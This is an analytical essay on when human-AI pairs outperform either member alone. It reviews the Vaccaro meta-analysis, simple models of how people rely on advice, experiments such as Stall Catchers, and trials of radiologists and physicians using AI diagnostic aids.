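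The same doubt applies to the other features that made a significant difference to synergy. Synergy was lower for two-way choices (−0.53) and numerical estimates (−0.81) than for choices among several categories (0.11), and lower for simple statistical models (−0.59) than for deep neural networks (−0.02). By type of data, it ranged from −1.08 for numbers to 0.07 for images. It rose from −0.56 in 2020 to 0.11 in 2023. In each of these comparisons, the groups with more synergy also had machines that were weaker relative to the people using them. Vaccaro and colleagues tested each feature separately, so we can't tell from their analysis how much any of them matters once relative skill is held constant. Augmentation also varied significantly with the type of data, from 0.25 for video to 0.84 for both images and numbers, and with the design of the experiment. It was larger when the same people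 worked with and without the machine (0.74) than when different people did (0.52).

### Why relative skill matters

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than a machine overall are also better at deciding when to trust it. Malone, a co-author, puts it slightly differently in MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, saying that the better human is "probably better than AI at knowing when to trust the AI". In both versions, the knowledge that makes someone good at the task is also supposed to help them judge advice about it.

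A simpler account requires no judgement of advice at all. Suppose a person who is right with probability p follows a machine that is right with probability a in a random share r of their disagreements. On yes-or-no questions, the pair's accuracy is

$$(1-r)\,p + r\,a$$

which always lies between the two members' scores. Partial reliance therefore pulls the result towards the weaker member. This explains why pairs did better than the person and worse than the machine when the machine was ahead. It can't explain the gain of 0.46 when people were ahead, because random reliance on a weaker machine can only lower their accuracy. Vaccaro and colleagues make this point themselves, noting that a simple average could never produce synergy.

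People must therefore have some ability to tell good advice from bad, but those who are better at the task don't necessarily have more of it. H is the chance that a person who was wrong takes correct advice, and F is the chance that a person who was right takes incorrect advice. The table shows three ways of using advice for two pairs with independent errors, with H and F the same for both pairs.

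| How the person uses advice | Person 80%, machine 70% | Person 70%, machine 80% |
|---|---|---|
| At random (H = F = 0.4) | 76.0% | 74.0% |
| Selectively, favouring own answer (H = 0.4, F = 0.1) | 83.2% | 78.2% |
| Selectively, favouring the machine (H = 0.9, F = 0.6) | 78.2% | 83.2% |

The middle row matches the pattern in the meta-analysis. There is synergy only when the person is better than the machine, although the person gains more when the machine is better (8.2 points against 3.2). The person judges advice equally well in both cases, so a moderate ability to tell good advice from bad and a habit of favouring one's own answer are enough to produce this pattern. Many earlier experiments found that habit, including the one in which radiologists gave too little weight to a machine's evidence. The bottom row shows the opposite pattern, so if people came to favour machines' answers, synergy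 should become more common where the machine is better.

Relative skill sets a bar that the person's selectivity has to clear. Write a member's odds as the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. With independent errors, the pair beats the person alone when

$$\frac{H}{F} > \frac{\text{person's odds}}{\text{machine's odds}}$$

and beats the machine alone when

$$\frac{1-F}{1-H} > \frac{\text{machine's odds}}{\text{person's odds}}$$

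The left side of the second line is the rate at which people overrule the machine when it is wrong, divided by the rate at which they overrule it when it is right. Deciding between the two explanations requires measuring whether H and F differ between stronger and weaker judges.

### Hotel reviews, birds and satellite images

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate their explanation with two tasks from one experiment. The machine was 73% accurate at spotting fake hotel reviews, compared with 55% for people and 69% for the pair. It was also 73% accurate at identifying birds, but people reached 81% and the pair 90%. The machine's accuracy, the screen layout and the source of participants were the same in both tasks, so the comparison appears to isolate the effect of relative skill.

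*Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) reports the experiment, and the details make the example less convincing. The "machine" was a script that gave a fixed number of wrong answers. It got 19 of 20 ordinary items right, but only two of five items of one difficult kind and one of five of another. One group worked alone, and the other two saw the machine's answers. On the ten difficult items, the third group also saw a warning that gave the machine's accuracy on that kind of item or named the two classes it tended to confuse.

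The pair scores of 69% and 90% seem to belong to the group with warnings. Cabrera and colleagues report that this group beat unaided people by about 14 points on reviews and 8 on birds, and that it was the only group to show synergy on birds. Those participants did not have to work out when to trust the machine. People who used the machine without warnings did worse on two similar species of woodpecker than people who had no machine. They could tell the birds apart but accepted the machine's wrong answers anyway, so being better than the machine at the task was evidently not enough for them to know when to reject its advice.

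The hotel reviews are also a problem for the explanation. There were only two possible answers, so anyone warned that the machine was right 20% of the time on a type of review could have given the opposite answer and been right 80% of the time. Someone who couldn't spot a fake at all could have scored 87% (26 of 30) by following the machine on ordinary reviews and reversing its answers on the marked ones. The people who saw the warnings scored about 69%. They failed to use the information, perhaps because it didn't occur to them to reverse the machine's answers.

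In a third task, not shown in the illustration, people working alone classified about 90% of satellite images correctly, which put them further ahead of the machine than they were on birds. Neither the machine's answers nor the warnings significantly changed their overall accuracy. Being more accurate than the machine therefore does not guarantee synergy, especially when there is little room to improve.

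### Weak, middling and strong players

A better test would compare people of different skill on the same task with the same machine. Inkpen, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) did this in *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity* with 58 players of Stall Catchers. In this online game, volunteers help Alzheimer's research by judging from videos of mouse brains whether blood in a vessel is flowing or stalled. The players judged 40 videos alone, practised with a simulated aid that was right 75% of the time, and then judged another 40 with its help. The researchers sorted them into three groups by their accuracy without the aid.

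| | Low (16 players) | Middle (33) | High (9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy alone | 51% | 68% | 88% |
| Accuracy with the aid | 67% | 74% | 88% |
| Agreed with the aid when it was right | 77% | 77% | 91% |
| Agreed with the aid when it was wrong | 64% | 40% | 20% |
| Estimated H | 54% | 29% | 22% |
| Estimated F | 29% | 12% | 9% |

The best players accepted the most right advice and the least wrong advice, but this is weaker support for Vaccaro and colleagues than it seems. Somebody who is right 88% of the time will agree with 88% of right advice and only 12% of wrong advice without looking at it. The last two rows allow for this with an estimate of how often the advice changed a player's answer, assuming the players would otherwise have been as accurate as before. By that measure, the low group took good advice about 1.8 times as often as bad, the middle group 2.5 times and the high group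 2.4 times. The weakest players seem to have been less selective. The middle and high groups were about equally selective, although the figures for nine people are very uncertain.

The groups differed more in how high H had to be relative to F for advice to help them. With an aid that was 75% accurate, the low group would benefit if H was more than about a third of F, and the middle group if H was more than 0.7 times F. The high group needed H to be 2.4 times F to break even, which is roughly the ratio it achieved. A middling player can therefore gain from advice when a strong player who judges it equally well does not.

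Sorting people by a score and then measuring improvement from that same score can exaggerate such differences, because some of the worst players will have been unlucky and some of the best lucky. An earlier practice round of 20 videos provides a separate baseline, on which the low group scored 53%, the middle group 68% and the high group 83%. Measured from that baseline, the low group still gained the most, at 14 points. The high group gained about five, so the aid may have helped them too.

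The type of mistake the aid made also mattered. Players were better at recognising flowing vessels (75%) than stalled ones (57%). Inkpen and colleagues gave each player one of three versions of the aid, all right 75% of the time. One was equally good at both kinds of vessel, one caught 95% of flowing vessels but only 55% of stalled ones, and one caught 95% of stalled vessels but only 55% of flowing ones. In the middle group, accuracy rose from 70% to 80% with the version that was good at finding stalls, and by about four points with each of the others. Six of the eight middle players with the stall-finding version were more accurate than the aid itself, compared with five of 13 and two of 12 with the other versions. The groups are small, but the result makes sense, because the stall-finding version was good at the vessels players found harder and made most of its mistakes on the ones they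 were better at judging.

Among players who answered the survey, 16 of the 30 whose accuracy improved rated the aid as better than themselves, compared with one of the 11 whose accuracy fell. Yet 72% said they did not know, or were unsure whether they knew, what kinds of errors the aid was making. Players may have benefited from recognising roughly how good the aid was, without learning where it failed.

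### Experience among doctors

Professional standing and accuracy are hard to tell apart in a game that mixes beginners with veterans. In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) studied 140 radiologists, all qualified, who read chest X-rays with and without a machine's predictions. The work is closely related to Agarwal and colleagues' experiment. On a scale of 0 to 100, the predictions raised some radiologists' average error by as much as 1.3 points and lowered others' by as much as 1.4. Without the predictions, the radiologists' errors ranged from about 6 to 14 points.

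Yu and colleagues found that none of the usual signs of expertise they examined (years of experience, specialisation in chest radiology and experience with AI tools) reliably predicted which radiologists would benefit from AI assistance. When they combined all three to identify the radiologists likely to gain most, those radiologists improved by 0.07 points on average, compared with 0.09 for the rest.

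Accuracy on the task did not reliably predict the benefit either. In an initial analysis, each extra point of error when radiologists worked alone was associated with about 0.36 points more improvement. But a radiologist who happens to read a case badly will probably read it better the next time, with or without a machine. When Yu and colleagues measured skill on one set of patients and improvement on another, the relationship was no longer statistically significant. The machine's accuracy on the case did matter, since its mistakes made radiologists less accurate.

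This appears to contradict the Stall Catchers results, where weak players gained most. One likely reason is that trained radiologists differ much less from one another than the players did, whose scores ranged from 51% to 88%. Most of the radiologists were probably also less accurate than the machine, as in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, which makes Yu and colleagues' study a weak test of relative skill. The study is still good evidence against deciding who gets an aid by seniority.

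Other studies of seniority are mixed.

- *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* describes 28 physicians at four levels, from doctors just out of residency to consultants in blood diseases. The less specialised doctors scored significantly lower at first, but after everyone had seen a language model's suggestions, the levels no longer differed significantly. With five cases and seven doctors per level, real differences could have gone unnoticed.
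- *Deep Learning Algorithms Versus Radiologists in Digital Breast Tomosynthesis*, a meta-analysis of breast scans, found no significant improvement from assistance for either junior or senior radiologists.
- *Diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted versus independent physician interpretation for bone fractures* found that junior doctors using AI were less accurate than seniors using it, but only after adjusting for the type of scan. That comparison doesn't show which group gained more.

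Doctors' professional standing may still affect whether they listen to advice. Inkpen and colleagues describe an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which human experts wrote all the advice about chest X-rays, but some of it was labelled as coming from an AI. Radiologists rated the advice with the AI label as lower in quality, while physicians with less expertise in the task did not. A specialist who discounts advice because it comes from a machine will have a low H, however well they read X-rays.

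### Physicians with language models

With language models, researchers can study professionals working with a machine that is clearly better than they are, at least on written cases. Three randomised trials with physicians report scores for the doctors, the model and the two together. The last column shows how much of the gap between the doctors' score and the model's was closed when they worked together.

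| Trial | Doctors without the model | Doctors with it | Model alone | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2024) | 74% | 76% | 92% | 11% |
| Doctors trained to use a language model (2025) | 43% | 71% | 83% | 71% |
| Custom GPT-4 system, doctor answers first (2026) | 75% | 82% | 87% | 58% |
| Custom GPT-4 system, model answers first (2026) | 75% | 85% | 87% | 83% |

The 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues gave 50 physicians complex written cases and let half of them use GPT-4 along with their usual resources. The two groups' scores differed by two points, which could be due to chance. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of such evidence, notes that the trial did not test why the model's advantage disappeared. Goh and colleagues suggested that doctors asked the model poor questions, stuck to their first ideas, or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted them.

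In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, doctors trained to use a language model scored nearly 29 points higher with it than similarly trained colleagues did with conventional resources. The model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors who used it. Training seems to help, but because both groups were trained, the trial does not show how much of the benefit came from the training.

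Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, changed the model's behaviour instead. Their system had the doctor and the model each analyse a case, then listed where they agreed and disagreed and commented on each diagnosis. Seventy physicians took part, and years of experience made no significant difference to the results. Neither arrangement scored significantly below the model alone, but neither beat it. (The paper's results put the model's average at 87%, while its abstract gives 90%, which would lower the share of the gap closed to about half with the doctor first and two-thirds with the model first.)

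Everett and colleagues used the same cases and scoring as Goh and colleagues, and attribute the larger gains to the system's collaborative design. This is plausible but unproven, because no doctors in the new trial used an ordinary chatbot. Doctors may also have become more used to language models since 2024. The design also made the two opinions less independent. In a sample of cases where the doctor answered first, all three of the doctor's diagnoses appeared in the model's supposedly independent list 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the model went first. The model seems to have copied the doctors, so agreement between them was weaker evidence than it appeared.

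Assistance doesn't always improve doctors' decisions. When doctors answered first and then consulted the system, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases and fell in 8%. MedPage Today (2026) reports a randomised trial in rheumatology in which a system certified in Europe left doctors' accuracy almost unchanged but saved them time.

These trials fit the meta-analysis, since most showed augmentation and none showed synergy. The doctors were so far behind the model that they could gain a lot even by using its advice imperfectly. Both the trials with small gains and those with large gains tested doctors, so professional standing can't explain why some pairs closed much more of the gap between doctor and model than others.

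### What people can add to a stronger machine

The systems in the meta-analysis are old. Its search ended in June 2023, 107 of its 370 results came from simple statistical models, and another 65 came from machines that researchers simulated. Even GPT-4, used in two of the trials with doctors, is far behind current models. The estimate of −0.23 is therefore an average for people working with the machines of 2020 to 2023 on tasks researchers chose, and there is no reason to expect the same average today.

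AI's diagnostic skill has risen quickly relative to doctors'. *Quo Vadis, AI-Empowered Doctor?* cites a review of 83 studies in which earlier generative models were right 52% of the time, about as often as non-specialist doctors and much less often than specialists. Medical Economics reports that OpenAI's 2025 model o3 put the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 internists did so in 15.9% of a subset of them. Such tests can understate doctors' ability. In another comparison that Medical Economics describes, physicians had to work without colleagues, textbooks or the internet. But on written cases, at least, AI alone now does better than many doctors.

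Synergy becomes much harder to achieve as the machine improves. Suppose a person is right 75% of the time, a machine is right 95% of the time, and their errors are independent. To do better together than the machine alone, the person must, when the two disagree, overrule the machine more than six times as often when it is wrong as when it is right. If the machine is right 99% of the time, the ratio must exceed 33. Positively correlated errors raise the required ratio further. Consistent with this, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky estimate that dividing fact-checking between people and a leading model of mid-2026 would be only negligibly more accurate than leaving it all to the model.

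People can more easily improve on a machine's decisions when they know something it doesn't. Doctors mostly lack this advantage in written cases, because they and the model read the same text. At a bedside, a doctor may notice that a patient is frightened or has stopped taking a drug. In Agarwal and colleagues' study, radiologists did better when they had clinical histories, which the machine lacked. *Human AI collaboration lifts diagnostic decisions* summarises a 2025 study in which Lam and colleagues found that physicians' input made language models better at diagnosing complex cases, though the number of cases was limited. Doctors would have less of an information advantage over a model that could question and examine patients itself.

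Another argument for keeping people involved is that they may catch rare but terrible mistakes. A referee of the meta-analysis made this argument in Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*, objecting that one member of a team usually outperforms the other on average and that people supervise machines because of unusual cases. Suppose a machine makes 10 errors in 10,000 cases. A supervisor catches five of them but wrongly overrules the machine in 50 other cases. The pair makes 45 more errors than the machine alone, so a measure such as g, calculated from accuracy, would show a loss. The supervision is still worthwhile if each error caught is more than ten times as bad as each error introduced.

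Vaccaro and colleagues accepted the point and recommended measures that account for how serious different errors are. But the argument holds only if supervisors catch the terrible mistakes, which average accuracy can't show. Experiments would have to include enough of those mistakes to measure how often people catch them.
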